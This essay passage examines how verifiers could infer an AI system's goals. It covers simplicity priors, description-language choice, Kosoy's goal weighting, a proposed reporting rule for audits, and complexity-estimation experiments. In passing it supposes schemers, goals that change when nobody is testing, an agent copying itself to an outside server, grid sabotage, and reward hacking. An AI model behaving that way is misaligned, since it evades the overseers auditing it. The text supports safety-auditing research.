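The behaviour of other trained copies is evidence of what an untested copy would do, and using it requires no description language or counting of bits. If a company trains 1,000 copies of the maze agent from different random starting points, moves the green exit to the right, and finds that 900 of them follow the exit, the odds that an untested copy would do so are about nine to one.

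However, these odds are about behaviour, so they cannot distinguish between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. To choose between them, the verifier would have to match each pair to a different algorithm inside the network and show that training favours one of these algorithms.

Carlsmith's discussion also contains a reason to be wary of simplicity as a standard. Networks may favour simple functions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, so favouring simplicity makes their predictions more accurate. But unless some strong form of moral realism is true, there is no "true goal" for the network to get right, so a simple goal is no more accurate than a complicated one. A training process that favoured simple goals would resemble a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple moral theory, out of a habit that is useful elsewhere.

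An interpretationist might answer that simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation good, whether or not it helped the network. This position is consistent, but it is hard to see why it would support using the network's vocabulary, since the interpreter is the one who has to understand and use the interpretation.

Assuming a strong bias towards simple goals also leads to odd predictions. Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a network with a detailed model of the world. If training selects hard enough for simple goals, it should produce schemers that want hydrogen even when the training was entirely about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical, and expects goals to have more to do with what came up in training. The simplicity argument could account for this if whatever comes up in training becomes easier for the network to pursue, but then the goal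 the developers intended would become easier to pursue too, because it came up more than almost anything else.

### Alice's cards

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what we could learn from an agent's algorithm in addition to its behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her two kings and the shared cards give her a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except a pair of tens. Bob is unlikely to have the tens, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand.

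She may want to win the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice:

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | her cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the chance is | above one half | below one half |
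| In this hand | thinks she will win, so calls | thinks she will lose, so calls |

The action is the same, but anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants the money without comparing the lengths of the two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the reader must be confident that variables with names such as "P_win" mean what they seem to mean.

The condition matters more than it may appear to. Suppose we take the program for money and rename the number it computes from the cards from "P_win" to "P_lose". The program now calls when P_lose is above one half. Read literally, this Alice wants to lose and believes that strong cards make losing likely. Her opposite goal and her mistaken belief cancel out exactly, as in a sign-reversed pair. The original two programs would act differently on other hands, since the Alice who wants Bob would fold good cards if he looked nervous. The renamed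 program always acts the same as the program for money, because a computer carries out the same steps for both.

A reader could try to choose a name for the number by checking what it correlates with. Over many hands, it is high when Alice goes on to win, so "P_win" seems right. This inference assumes that Alice's beliefs are mostly true, as Lewis's principles of charity require. The assumption is a good one for most agents, but it comes from the reader, not the program, and the reader would also need it to interpret a neural network.

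### Choosing the features

A neural network has no variable names. Suppose the maze agent's network represents an exit by two numbers, g, which is higher for greener exits, and l, which is higher for exits further to the left. "Wants green" then refers to one number. Another network could instead store the sum s = g + l and the difference d = g − l, and with suitable weights in the next layer it would behave identically. In that network "wants green" refers to two numbers, because g = (s + d)/2, while "wants exits that are green or on the left, and preferably both" refers only to s.

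In some layers a nonlinear function acts on each unit's activation separately, which is a reason to treat single units as the basic terms of the language. But single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, so analysts commonly train a second network to break the activity down into a list of features, whose length they choose. In a list of 2^10 features, "helping the user" and "the user's approval" might have one entry each, and each would take 10 bits to specify. In a list of 2^20 features, approval might still have one entry, which takes 20 bits, while helping has split into eight kinds of help, which take 160 bits in total. Approval is then 140 bits simpler than helping, although the network has not changed.

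Finding a feature also does not establish that the system has a matching goal. The maze agent would need a feature for green whether it sought green exits or avoided green obstacles. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind methods based on behaviour and methods based on a system's internals, and one of its questions is how to distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it.

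Changing the features can help with this. If an analyst overwrites g with l, and the agent then heads for left exits as skilfully as it used to head for green ones, that is good evidence that one part of the network sets the destination and the rest does the steering. The experiment gives the same planner a new goal, which people who observe other people cannot do. But it does not settle the sign of R. The agent may have wanted R before the change and R′ after it, or it may have wanted −R and then −R′, with a planner that always seeks the lowest score. Both readings predict the same result for every such experiment.

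### Kosoy's programs

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has worked on a way to attribute goals to programs that doesn't depend on the names an observer gives their parts. Her method builds on a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In this theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together, so it can specify which programs the world is running.

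In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains how to test whether the physical world is running a given program. The example is a program whose input is a red room and whose output is which hand to lift, left or right. If the world would look different depending on whether the output is "left" or "right", it is running that program with a red room as input. If the world would look the same either way, there is no reason to think so. If the two cases partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines how probable it is that the program is running.

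Kosoy moved away from the agent's own point of view because strange hypotheses can be short when stated in the agent's terms, which also matters for the proposal to use a system's own concepts. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. In the AI's own terms, "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics never change". In terms of physics, the first hypothesis is far more complicated, because nothing is special about one camera. Goals with exceptions become shorter to describe in the same way. "Help the user, except when nobody is testing" may need only one extra pointer in a network that has a feature for being tested.

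The rule for goals comes from PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would identify the people who existed before it and serve their goals. It gives each possible goal R of a program the weight

w(R) = 2^(−K(R)) / P(R),

where P(R) is the chance that a policy drawn at random from some prior over policies does at least as well by R as the program does. A goal gains weight if it is short and if the program is unusually good at achieving it.

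Suppose that only about one in 2^20 random policies, or one in a million, reaches the goal square as reliably as the grid agent, and that describing this goal takes 12 bits. The goal's weight is then 2^(20 − 12), or 256. The reward of zero everywhere has a weight of at most one, because every policy does equally well by it. The goal of avoiding the square has a weight of only about 2^(−12), because nearly every policy avoids it at least as well as the agent. Simplicity could not separate a goal from its negative in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, but here the goal outweighs its negative by about a million to one because of an added assumption that programs tend to be good at achieving their goals.

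*Finding Goals in the World Model* describes a related method, which infers a person's policy and goal together. The method should attribute people's irrational behaviour to lower intelligence, because adding strange exceptions to their goals would make those goals more complex. A commenter on the post objected that Armstrong had shown that a simplicity prior is too weak for this. The method assumes more than simplicity, but it then has to weigh simplicity against intelligence. The post says that equal weights are unlikely to be right and that the best trade-off can probably be found by seeing what works.

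That trade-off can determine which reading is favoured. Suppose "wants the goal square" takes 20 bits to describe and the grid agent scores 45 bits for competence under it, while "wants the goal square and, a little, the key" takes 35 bits and the agent scores 63. With equal weights, the second reading leads by 28 to 25, which gives it odds of 8 to 1. If each bit of description counts double, the first leads by 5 to −7, which gives it odds of 4,096 to 1. Testing which weighting works would require agents whose goals were already known.

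#### Where the reference machine enters

Kosoy's approach uses a description language at several points. The theory needs a list of programs, which she describes to Filan as something like all the programs for some universal Turing machine. It also needs a simplicity prior over hypotheses. The article does not define this prior explicitly, although she thinks one could easily build something like Solomonoff's. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the reply to a question about priors calls finding the "ultimate prior" for general intelligence a big open problem. The rule for goals also needs K(R) and a prior over policies.

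The list of running programs may also depend on the observer. Anything a hypothesis takes for granted automatically counts as something the physical world is computing, and a hypothesis is somebody's belief. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent who holds the belief is itself part of the physical world, so the list may be objective in some sense. They leave a proper theory of this for later.

The prior over policies can change the verdict completely. If it gives every sequence of actions the same probability and the agent makes 10,000 two-way choices, only one sequence in 2^10,000 matches what the agent does. The agent therefore achieves the goal "take exactly these steps" better than almost any other policy would. If the policy takes 4,000 bits to describe, this goal has a weight of about 2^6,000, and the method returns one of the degenerate pairs. A simplicity prior over policies prevents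 this, because the chance of drawing the agent's policy is then about 2^(−4,000), which cancels the penalty for describing it.

One could try to avoid relying on a reference machine by measuring length relative to the system's own code. Kosoy and Appel suggest such a measure for a different purpose, to help one kind of agent give reasonable weight to the world view of another. Applied to goals, this purest form of the proposal to use the system's own language would let a description refer to any part of the network without adding to its length.

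If only the descriptions of goals may refer to the network, "take exactly the steps that this network takes" needs only a few bits to describe and still gets full credit for competence. No other goal can beat it by more than those few bits, because the network's own policy is always among those that do at least as well as the network, whatever the goal. If the prior over policies may also refer to the network, that policy becomes easy to draw at random. With a 20-bit description, it comes up about once in a million draws, so no goal can get more than about 20 bits of credit for competence. Any goal with a longer description then gets a weight below one and loses to the verdict that the network wants nothing, unless the reward of zero takes as many bits to describe.

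## The view that the verifier may choose the language and must declare it

None of mathematics, physics or an AI's own internals fully determines the description language, so somebody has to choose part of it. One view accepts this and holds that a verdict about a goal is always relative to a language, and that a verifier may choose the language if they publicly declare the choice. Its main ideas come from Solomonoff, Dennett and Armstrong, none of whom was writing about audits of AI systems.

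### The reference machine as prior knowledge

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* lists "Is complexity objective?" among its questions, because it is odd for a formal version of Occam's razor to leave the choice of machine open. Solomonoff decided that it should be left open. In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), he recalls that he long considered this dependence on a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine to remove it, but when he thought he had found one, he realised that he had no use for it.

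Solomonoff's reason was that anyone making a prediction has two kinds of information, the data and what they knew before they saw it. People can make predictions without data but not without prior knowledge. Choosing the reference machine lets them put that knowledge into the calculation, which they could not do if everyone had to use the same machine for every problem. Scientists already store much of their knowledge as definitions, which shorten the hypotheses that use them. Solomonoff adds that changes to a programming language can express any prior. He counts this as an advantage, although the sceptic used the same fact to argue that simplicity is empty.

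Solomonoff compares two physicians. One uses everything she has learned, including her own experience with patients. The other tries to be objective and goes strictly by the book. He says that as a lawyer he might prefer to defend the second physician's decisions in court, but as a patient he would prefer the first. A safety team that only wants the right answer for itself is in the patient's position, while an auditor who has to convince other people is closer to the lawyer's.

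If a language represents prior knowledge, we can ask a verifier what knowledge justifies it. In the green-exit example, once the exit has moved, each run in which the agent follows it adds about 3.2 bits in favour of green. The colour vocabulary's 12-bit head start for green equals the evidence from nearly four such runs. A verifier can justify that head start if they have watched many similar agents follow colours, but not if they only took the vocabulary from image-recognition software.

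### Patterns that several observers can find

Dennett's defence of relativity starts from the question of whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way of talking. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers it by comparing description lengths. He prints six frames of 900 dots, in which a program has drawn five black squares on white and then added random errors. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits plus a short description of the squares. In the noisiest frame, describing the squares saves nothing.

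Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The same data can therefore contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects fewer errors. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks neither has to be wrong. He thinks the choice between their patterns depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation each pattern requires.

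Dennett also considers whether someone could cheat by giving each frame a name and sending only the name. He answers that a name has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible frame needs names of up to 900 bits. But Müller's trick still works against this, because a code can give one random frame a one-bit name and make every other description one bit longer. That code covers every frame, and the random frame passes Dennett's test in it.

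*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, by which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps the system to the pattern. This test penalizes far-fetched interpretations, which need longer programs, but someone still has to choose the programming language.

### Predicting people and satisfying them

Jones and Brown can check their patterns by betting, because a bad pattern loses money. Armstrong argues that good predictions are not enough to find out somebody's preferences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he contrasts his "preference stance" with Dennett's "intentional stance". The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. The preference stance treats a system as an agent in order to find preferences that someone could then satisfy.

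A stance that is good for predicting people may be bad for serving them. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that predicts human behaviour perfectly and concludes that people are fully rational. "It would not be wrong", he says. But if the AI used this conclusion to serve people, it would treat every lapse as something they wanted and help them lapse more often.

A verifier has both purposes. Dennett's defence of rival patterns applies when the verifier is predicting, for example, whether an agent will copy itself to an outside server next week. But as the grid agent showed, a record of good predictions is not enough to show whether a company can safely give the agent a better planner.

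Yet people often agree about each other's goals. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave everyone similar "empathy modules", which estimate preferences from behaviour, and prediction modules that use the estimates. Two people watching a third roughly agree on what that person wants, and the third person reaches the same view by introspection. Because the two kinds of module evolved together, the predictions are usually right, and the attributed preferences come to seem like plain facts.

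Armstrong gives an example in *Normative assumptions*, a post about emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. Nearly everyone counts anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, as a bias. If the seller insults or compliments the buyers instead, and this changes their offers in the same way, Armstrong finds the case harder to classify. If the whole exchange is also broadcast to the world, he would call the change perfectly rational. People apparently agree that public standing can matter to a person and that random numbers can't. A commenter adds that someone might even enjoy being anchored and pay extra for the experience.

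Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared views normative assumptions. An earlier post, *Normative assumptions*, describes one as anything that separates two planner-reward pairs with the same policy, and as equivalent to adjusting their prior probabilities. Since every prior corresponds to a code, a normative assumption can serve as part of a description language. For example, the assumption that random numbers do not matter to people might make the pair with anchoring in its planner a thousand times as probable as the pair with anchoring in its reward function. A language could express this by making the description of the first pair ten bits shorter. In this sense, people who agree about one another's goals would share a language for goals. Armstrong says that such assumptions are "not intrinsically correct or incorrect", because they are part of the definition of a person's reward function.

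#### What a small assumption can do

The earlier post also gives an example of a normative assumption. Somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are sincere, the person prefers the sword. They could still be either rational or anti-rational. If they are anti-rational, they want the sword and also want to lie about it, but bungle the lie.

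Suppose the person can also act to make the sword more likely, and always does. The anti-rational reading then requires a planner that is good at getting swords but bad at lying, which is more complicated than a planner that is good at both. The simplicity prior can now favour the rational reading, which it could not do without the assumption about regret. But that assumption may fail if the gift came from a beloved but formal relative, and listing such exceptions would make the assumption much longer.

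Some normative assumptions are short enough to publish in full. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong describes a rule that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that turns those scores into actions. If the rule can verify that the agent acts by running the second part on the first, it returns the first as the reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero. The rule can be much shorter than the reward functions it finds. But no program can make this check for all code, and Armstrong says the rule would return zero for a human brain. It would probably do the same for most neural networks.

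### When two declared languages disagree

If two verifiers declare their languages, calculate correctly and still reach opposite verdicts, they might conclude that there is no fact about which goal the system has. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks that rival interpretations can differ more seriously. In his example, Brown's interpretation of a woman called Ella implies that she will kill herself, while Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that if both interpretations do equally well in the long run, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

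Dennett would still call some interpretations simply wrong, such as the claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, which needs a further story to explain why. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a different reason why there might be no fact of the matter in the case of language models. These systems may be so unlike existing minds that nothing determines how our concepts apply to them, and it might then be better to ask how to redesign the concepts.

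The alternative is that one of the verifiers is wrong about the system. A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* says that he prefers a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. He accepts that turning preferences into numbers involves arbitrary choices, but says the same is true of temperatures. A scale could give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity favours neither, yet some things really are hotter than others. A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* argues that Armstrong's reasoning would also prove that computers have no files, since one could predict a computer's behaviour by simulating every particle in it, without mentioning files. People who believe in natural properties would also say that one of the verifiers may be wrong.

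Armstrong replies to the first commenter that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences by their own judgement. The comparison with temperature shows that an arbitrary scale can measure something real. But people can tell which of two things is hotter without choosing a scale, and the commenter can tell that he dislikes agony by feeling it. There is no agreed test of that kind for what an AI wants.

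If the rival goals predict different behaviour, at least one verifier has usually made a mistake by choosing a language that favours the wrong goal. This is clear on Solomonoff's view, where the choice of language reflects prior knowledge, which can be false. If the goals predict the same behaviour everywhere, behaviour cannot show that either verifier is wrong, and any argument that there is a fact about which goal the AI has must rest on something inside the system.

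A company does not have to settle this question before it acts. If two interpretations of an AI have equally good records and one implies that the AI will sabotage a power grid, the company has good reason to prepare for sabotage.

### A proposed rule for reporting verdicts

A reader cannot judge a simplicity-based verdict about an AI's goal without knowing which description language the verifier used, whether or not there is a further fact about the goal. The following rule is a proposal for reporting such verdicts, not an established practice.

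1. **Fix the language before seeing the system.** The verifier publishes the vocabulary, the format for writing planner-reward pairs, the method of counting bits and any normative assumptions. This prevents anyone from choosing a language to suit a finished log.
2. **State the lead in bits.** The verifier gives separate figures for the lead from description length and the lead from evidence, because only the first depends on the language. The report also says whether the lengths are exact or are those of the shortest descriptions found so far.
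3. **Name a class of acceptable languages.** This can be a list, or a limit on the translation costs to and from a named language. The verifier publishes it together with the language, before seeing the system.
4. **Report a verdict only if it holds across the class.** With a list, the verifier calculates the lead in every language. With a limit on translation costs, the verifier uses the survival condition. In both cases the lead has to exceed a margin chosen in advance. If it does not, the report says "no verdict" and states which languages favour which goal.

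Suppose the class contains the colour and position vocabularies from the green-exit example, and the margin is 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one. The verifier moves the green exit to the right and assumes, as before, that the agent goes the wrong way in one run out of ten.

| Runs, all to the green exit | Lead for green in the colour vocabulary | Lead for green in the position vocabulary | Report |
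|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 bits | −12 bits | No verdict |
| 4 | 24.7 bits | 0.7 bits | No verdict |
| 7 | 34.2 bits | 10.2 bits | Wants green |

The rule is much harder to satisfy when the verifier is comparing a goal with its negative. If the class contains a language that gives every planner-reward pair the same description length as its sign-reversed version, the lead in that language is always zero. To reach a verdict, the verifier has to exclude such languages and give a reason, perhaps that agents are usually better than chance at getting what they want. Most people would accept that reason, and those who don't can see that the verdict depends on it.

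### Who sets the class

Under this rule, the choice of class can decide the outcome, as the choice of language did before. If the class contains every universal machine, no comparison of goals will produce a verdict. If it contains only one language, the rule only makes the choice of language public. Two languages can disagree about the green exit by any amount even if both are among the c-reasonable languages that Armstrong and Mindermann define, which might seem a natural class.

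A developer who wants a particular result should not be the only one to set the class. Fixing the language in advance does little to restrain the developer, because it built the system and has been testing it for months. The developer can also pick a language that suits all its products. If "wants to help the user" takes 10 bits in that language and "wants the user's approval" takes 40, every model starts with odds of about a billion to one in favour of helping.

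An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how the choice of language can serve the interests of whoever makes it. A machine shows people manipulative advertisements, and they buy the product. On one reading, they are still rational and now want the product. On another, they want what they always wanted, but the advertisements have overridden their judgement. Both readings fit people's behaviour with and without the advertisements. An advertiser would have a strong incentive to declare a language in which the first reading has the shorter description.

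Honest developers can also build their own judgements into a system without noticing. Armstrong describes programmers who collect examples of clickbait, train a network on them and adjust it until the results look decent. They rely on their own sense of what readers really want, both in choosing the examples and in deciding when the results are good enough. He has no objection where people's judgements agree, but he expects the results to generalise poorly. Developers who write a vocabulary for the goals of AI systems would rely on their own judgement in the same way.

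Under this rule, adding a language to the class can turn a verdict into "no verdict", but it cannot create or reverse one. As a safeguard, auditors and critics could therefore be allowed to add languages that the developer could not remove. If regulators also treated "no verdict" as a failure to show that a system is safe, the developer would gain nothing by adding strange languages to block an unwelcome result.

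A competitor might still do so, because a single absurd language is enough to block every verdict. Solomonoff's account suggests limiting this by requiring anyone who adds a language to say what prior knowledge justifies the head starts it gives. The verifier who had watched similar agents follow colours could meet this requirement. Müller's rigged machine would fail it, since nobody knows anything that would make one particular million-bit string so probable. But somebody would have to judge the justifications, and they would bring their own normative assumptions.

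Even a panel with no stake in the result would draw its languages from human experience. Armstrong warns that people's empathy modules work well only in typical situations and may fail for strange beings such as AIs. "Thor is angry" was once a simple explanation of lightning for people who already had a word for anger, although a full account of an angry mind is far more complex than the laws of electromagnetism. Auditors from ten countries might all have a short word for spite, so calling an AI spiteful could be the simplest explanation of its behaviour in all their languages, even if it has nothing like spite inside it.

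## How far rankings change between languages that nobody rigged

A verifier who wants a verdict to hold in other description languages has to know how much ordinary languages differ. The invariance theorem gives only an upper limit on the difference, and the usual difference could be far smaller. The most direct measurements are of strings a few bits long, because a computer can run huge numbers of the small programs that might print them. Work on inferring goals gives less direct evidence, but it helps show where the choice of language affects the inference and how much it can matter.

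### Estimating complexity by counting

No program can compute K, but researchers can estimate it indirectly. According to the coding theorem, the probability that a random program prints a string is within a constant factor of 2^(−K). Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and their colleagues therefore run a very large number of small machines, count how often each string comes out, and take −log₂ of its frequency as an estimate of its complexity.

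In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues estimated the complexity of strings from how often Turing machines with five states and two symbols print them. There are 22^10 such machines, or about 27 trillion. They used symmetries to skip more than half of them and ran the rest for at most 500 steps, which still took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines printed 99,608 different strings. The string 0 made up 17.5% of the outputs, which gives it a complexity of 2.5 bits, while 0001 made up 0.34%, which gives it 8.2 bits.

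The Spearman rank correlation between these estimates and earlier ones from machines with four states was 0.93 for the 1,832 strings that both sets of machines printed. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The two estimates of a string's complexity never differed by more than about 5 bits, or by more than 3 bits for the quarter of strings ranked simplest. The gap in complexity between two strings could therefore change by up to about 10 bits.

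But four-state and five-state machines are hardly two languages, since every four-state machine is also a five-state machine that never uses its fifth state. Soler-Toscano and colleagues point out that the five-state set is so much larger that it could have given quite different results. The agreement is therefore informative about sample size, but it is weak evidence about what happens when somebody switches to another kind of machine.

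Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects to the whole method because the coding theorem holds only up to a constant. He thinks this constant is probably much larger than the small complexities in these experiments. If he is right, the figures are poor estimates of K. But they still measure how often ordinary machines print each string, and somebody could use those frequencies as a prior.

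### Different kinds of machine

Soler-Toscano and colleagues also claim that their method is robust to changes in the kind of machine, and quote Chaitin as agreeing that most reasonable formalisms give consistent measures. They cite Zenil and Delahaye's *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), which compared 2,000 Turing machines with 2,000 cellular automata and 2,000 tag systems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to their neighbours. A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. Zenil and Delahaye cut the outputs into short pieces, ranked the pieces of each length by frequency, and calculated the rank correlations. For pieces five bits long, their table gives two different values for each comparison.

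| Length of string | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 5 bits | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.021 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.039 | 0 |

These numbers are low. Zenil and Delahaye mainly wanted to know whether data from the physical world, such as DNA and photographs, resembles the output of simple programs, and even a weak correlation was evidence that it does. The table should discourage a verifier who hoped that ordinary languages would rank hypotheses alike.

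*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* gives much higher figures. Its correlations between two-state Turing machines and the 256 simplest cellular automata range from 0.44 to 0.94 for strings of 4 to 12 bits. One reason for the difference is that Delahaye and Zenil first merged each string with its reversal and its complement, the string with 0s and 1s swapped. They argue that 0000 and 1111 ought to have the same complexity, so a disagreement about which comes first is only noise. They also ranked very few of the merged groups, only 11 of 1,056 for strings of 12 bits.

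Merging a string with its complement is reasonable. A goal and its negative are a similar pair, but a verifier could not merge them, because it needs to determine which of the two an AI has.

Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, extended the comparison to weaker systems that are not universal, and reported that all the resulting estimates correlate in rank. For one of these systems, they took 40,000 grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings, and counted how many could build each string. The string 000000 came from 5,508 grammars and 01 from 2,688, so 000000 is simpler by this measure. The order was reversed on the five-state Turing machines, where 01 was among the six most common strings and 000000 came about sixtieth. This is because a grammar that can build a short run of zeros can often build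 a longer one with the same rules, whereas a Turing machine has to stop at the right length.

### A programming language against Turing machines

The most useful comparison for a verifier involves a language like those programmers use. In *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) designed a small language called IMP2, with variables, arithmetic, loops and conditions. They ran all its programs of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion, on a desktop computer in just over two days. Nearly all failed to halt properly, and the rest printed 145 different strings.

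Leyva-Acosta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between IMP2 and the Turing machines over all strings of up to six bits, but 0.0 within each length from three to six bits. The overall correlation was high only because both languages usually rank shorter strings as simpler than longer ones.

The cause seems to be the output format. IMP2 stores whole numbers and converts them into strings by their position in a list, so 7 becomes 000, 8 becomes 001, and 14 becomes 111. Small numbers tend to need shorter programs, so strings early in the list tend to rank as simpler. The Turing machine estimates give a string and its complement the same simplicity. When one ranking follows numerical order and the other always ties complements, the contributions of each complementary pair to the correlation cancel out, and the correlation is exactly zero. Nobody designed the format to favour 000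 over 111, but choosing some format is unavoidable, as Müller said.

Crude estimates are a less likely explanation for the disagreement between the two languages. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues also ranked the strings by the length of the shortest IMP2 program that printed them. Among strings of the same length, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.92 with the one based on frequencies, so two ways of measuring complexity in IMP2 agreed well even though the two languages did not agree at all. The researchers suggest that IMP2 might come closer to the Turing machines if someone ran many more programs, and they leave open whether their design choices made IMP2 less natural.

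However, most of the leads that reversed were tiny. On the five-state machines, the simplest 3-bit string leads the most complex by 0.11 bits, or odds of 1.08 to 1, which no verifier would rely on. The zero correlations show that ordinary languages disagree about close cases, but they are not evidence that changing the language often reverses a lead of 50 bits.

Rank correlations can also hide differences that matter to a verifier. Both experiments ranked 000 above 100, but 000 appeared about 31 times as often on the two-state machines and only 1.03 times as often on the five-state machines. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers collected outputs. In the earlier experiment they stopped the machines after a fixed number of steps, and in the later one they counted only machines that halted.

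### Languages for games and tasks

Descriptions of goals are much longer than six bits, and the languages for them have richer vocabularies. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a language based on the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. Each program has sections for how to play and how to score, and may have others for setting up and ending the game. The language's basic terms include relations such as "in", "on" and "the agent holds", and words for time such as "once", "then" and "until". A computer can score a record of a player's actions by running the program on it, so the program is a reward function.

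Davidson and colleagues used the language to generate new games, not to infer what players wanted from their behaviour. They still needed something like a prior, to score how plausible each program is as a human game. Their model bases this score on 89 features of the program, including the size and depth of its structure, rather than halving the program's weight for each extra bit. It learns how much each feature should count by comparing the real games with damaged copies, in which a random part has been regrown. A longer program can therefore score higher or lower, depending on what separates real games from damaged ones.

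Their data gives some idea of how many more bits unusual goals would need in a vocabulary fitted to human ones. They found 126 different structures in the games, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while the 63 that appeared only once accounted for about 12%. An efficient code for these games would use about 3.4 bits on average for one of the five and about 9 bits for a one-off structure. Replacing a one-off structure with a common one would therefore shorten the description by between 5 and 6 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1 in favour of the common one. If an AI's goal were unlike anything in the games, this penalty would apply to every unfamiliar part of it.

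The learned score was also less reliable for games that were less like the human examples. Davidson and colleagues had 100 people rate games without knowing where the games came from. Generated games that shared the general features of a human game were rated about as highly as real human games. Raters found the other generated games less human-like and less fun to watch, although the model had selected those for high scores too.

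*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for inferring goals from behaviour. The method alternates between guessing which courses of action would count as successes or failures, choosing guesses that would make the demonstration more likely, and sampling tasks that fit those guesses. In the main implementation, each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur and ends by accepting or rejecting the whole sequence. The method can identify a task from only one or two demonstrations. Because there are infinitely many possible tasks, the method has to make some more likely than others, and with so few demonstrations this preference may strongly influence which task it infers.

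Two common languages for describing tasks are automata and temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually" to ordinary logic. An invented example shows how much they can differ. A robot visits ten rooms in numerical order. It may want to visit all ten in that order, or all ten in any order.

- In temporal logic, the first goal is "eventually be in room 1, and after that eventually in room 2", and so on. The second is "eventually be in room 1, and eventually in room 2", and so on. With a notation that needs no brackets, both use exactly the same number of symbols.
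- An automaton for the first goal needs 11 states, to record how far the robot has got. An automaton for the second has to remember which rooms the robot has already visited, and there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of visited rooms. Written out as a full table, the first takes about 440 bits and the second about 102,000.

A verifier who counted bits in these tables would be certain that the robot cares about the order. One who counted symbols in temporal logic would have no reason to prefer either goal. Both languages are standard, and the difference between them is about 100,000 bits. A general-purpose language would remove most of this gap, because a short program could describe the larger table. The gap remains for verifiers who use restricted languages because they need to search them.

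In *GRACE* (2025), goals are written as computer code. A language model writes reward functions to explain demonstrations in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions, and an evolutionary search improves them. The language model's tendencies act as a prior, because the search can't choose a reward function that the model never writes. New agents learned successfully from the reward functions, but the first versions sometimes failed until the language model added terms for partial progress. A simplicity prior would penalize those extra terms, even when they make a reward function more useful. A reward function that trains a new agent well also may not be the one the original agent was following.

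### Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers now use the same methods on the systems that verifiers care about most. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained on human ratings, to reconstruct the objective they learned. It produces a separate reward network, breaks it into features, and looks for features associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended). An auditor can inspect the features and try to repair them.

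*IR³* contrasts its separate reward network with direct preference optimisation, a training method in which the implied reward depends on the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. That implied reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards an agent for whatever it was going to do anyway. A separate network is easier to analyse, but what an auditor finds in it may depend on the type of network and the list of features. Rebuilding the reward with several types of network and feature lists of different lengths would test whether the same hacking features appear each time.

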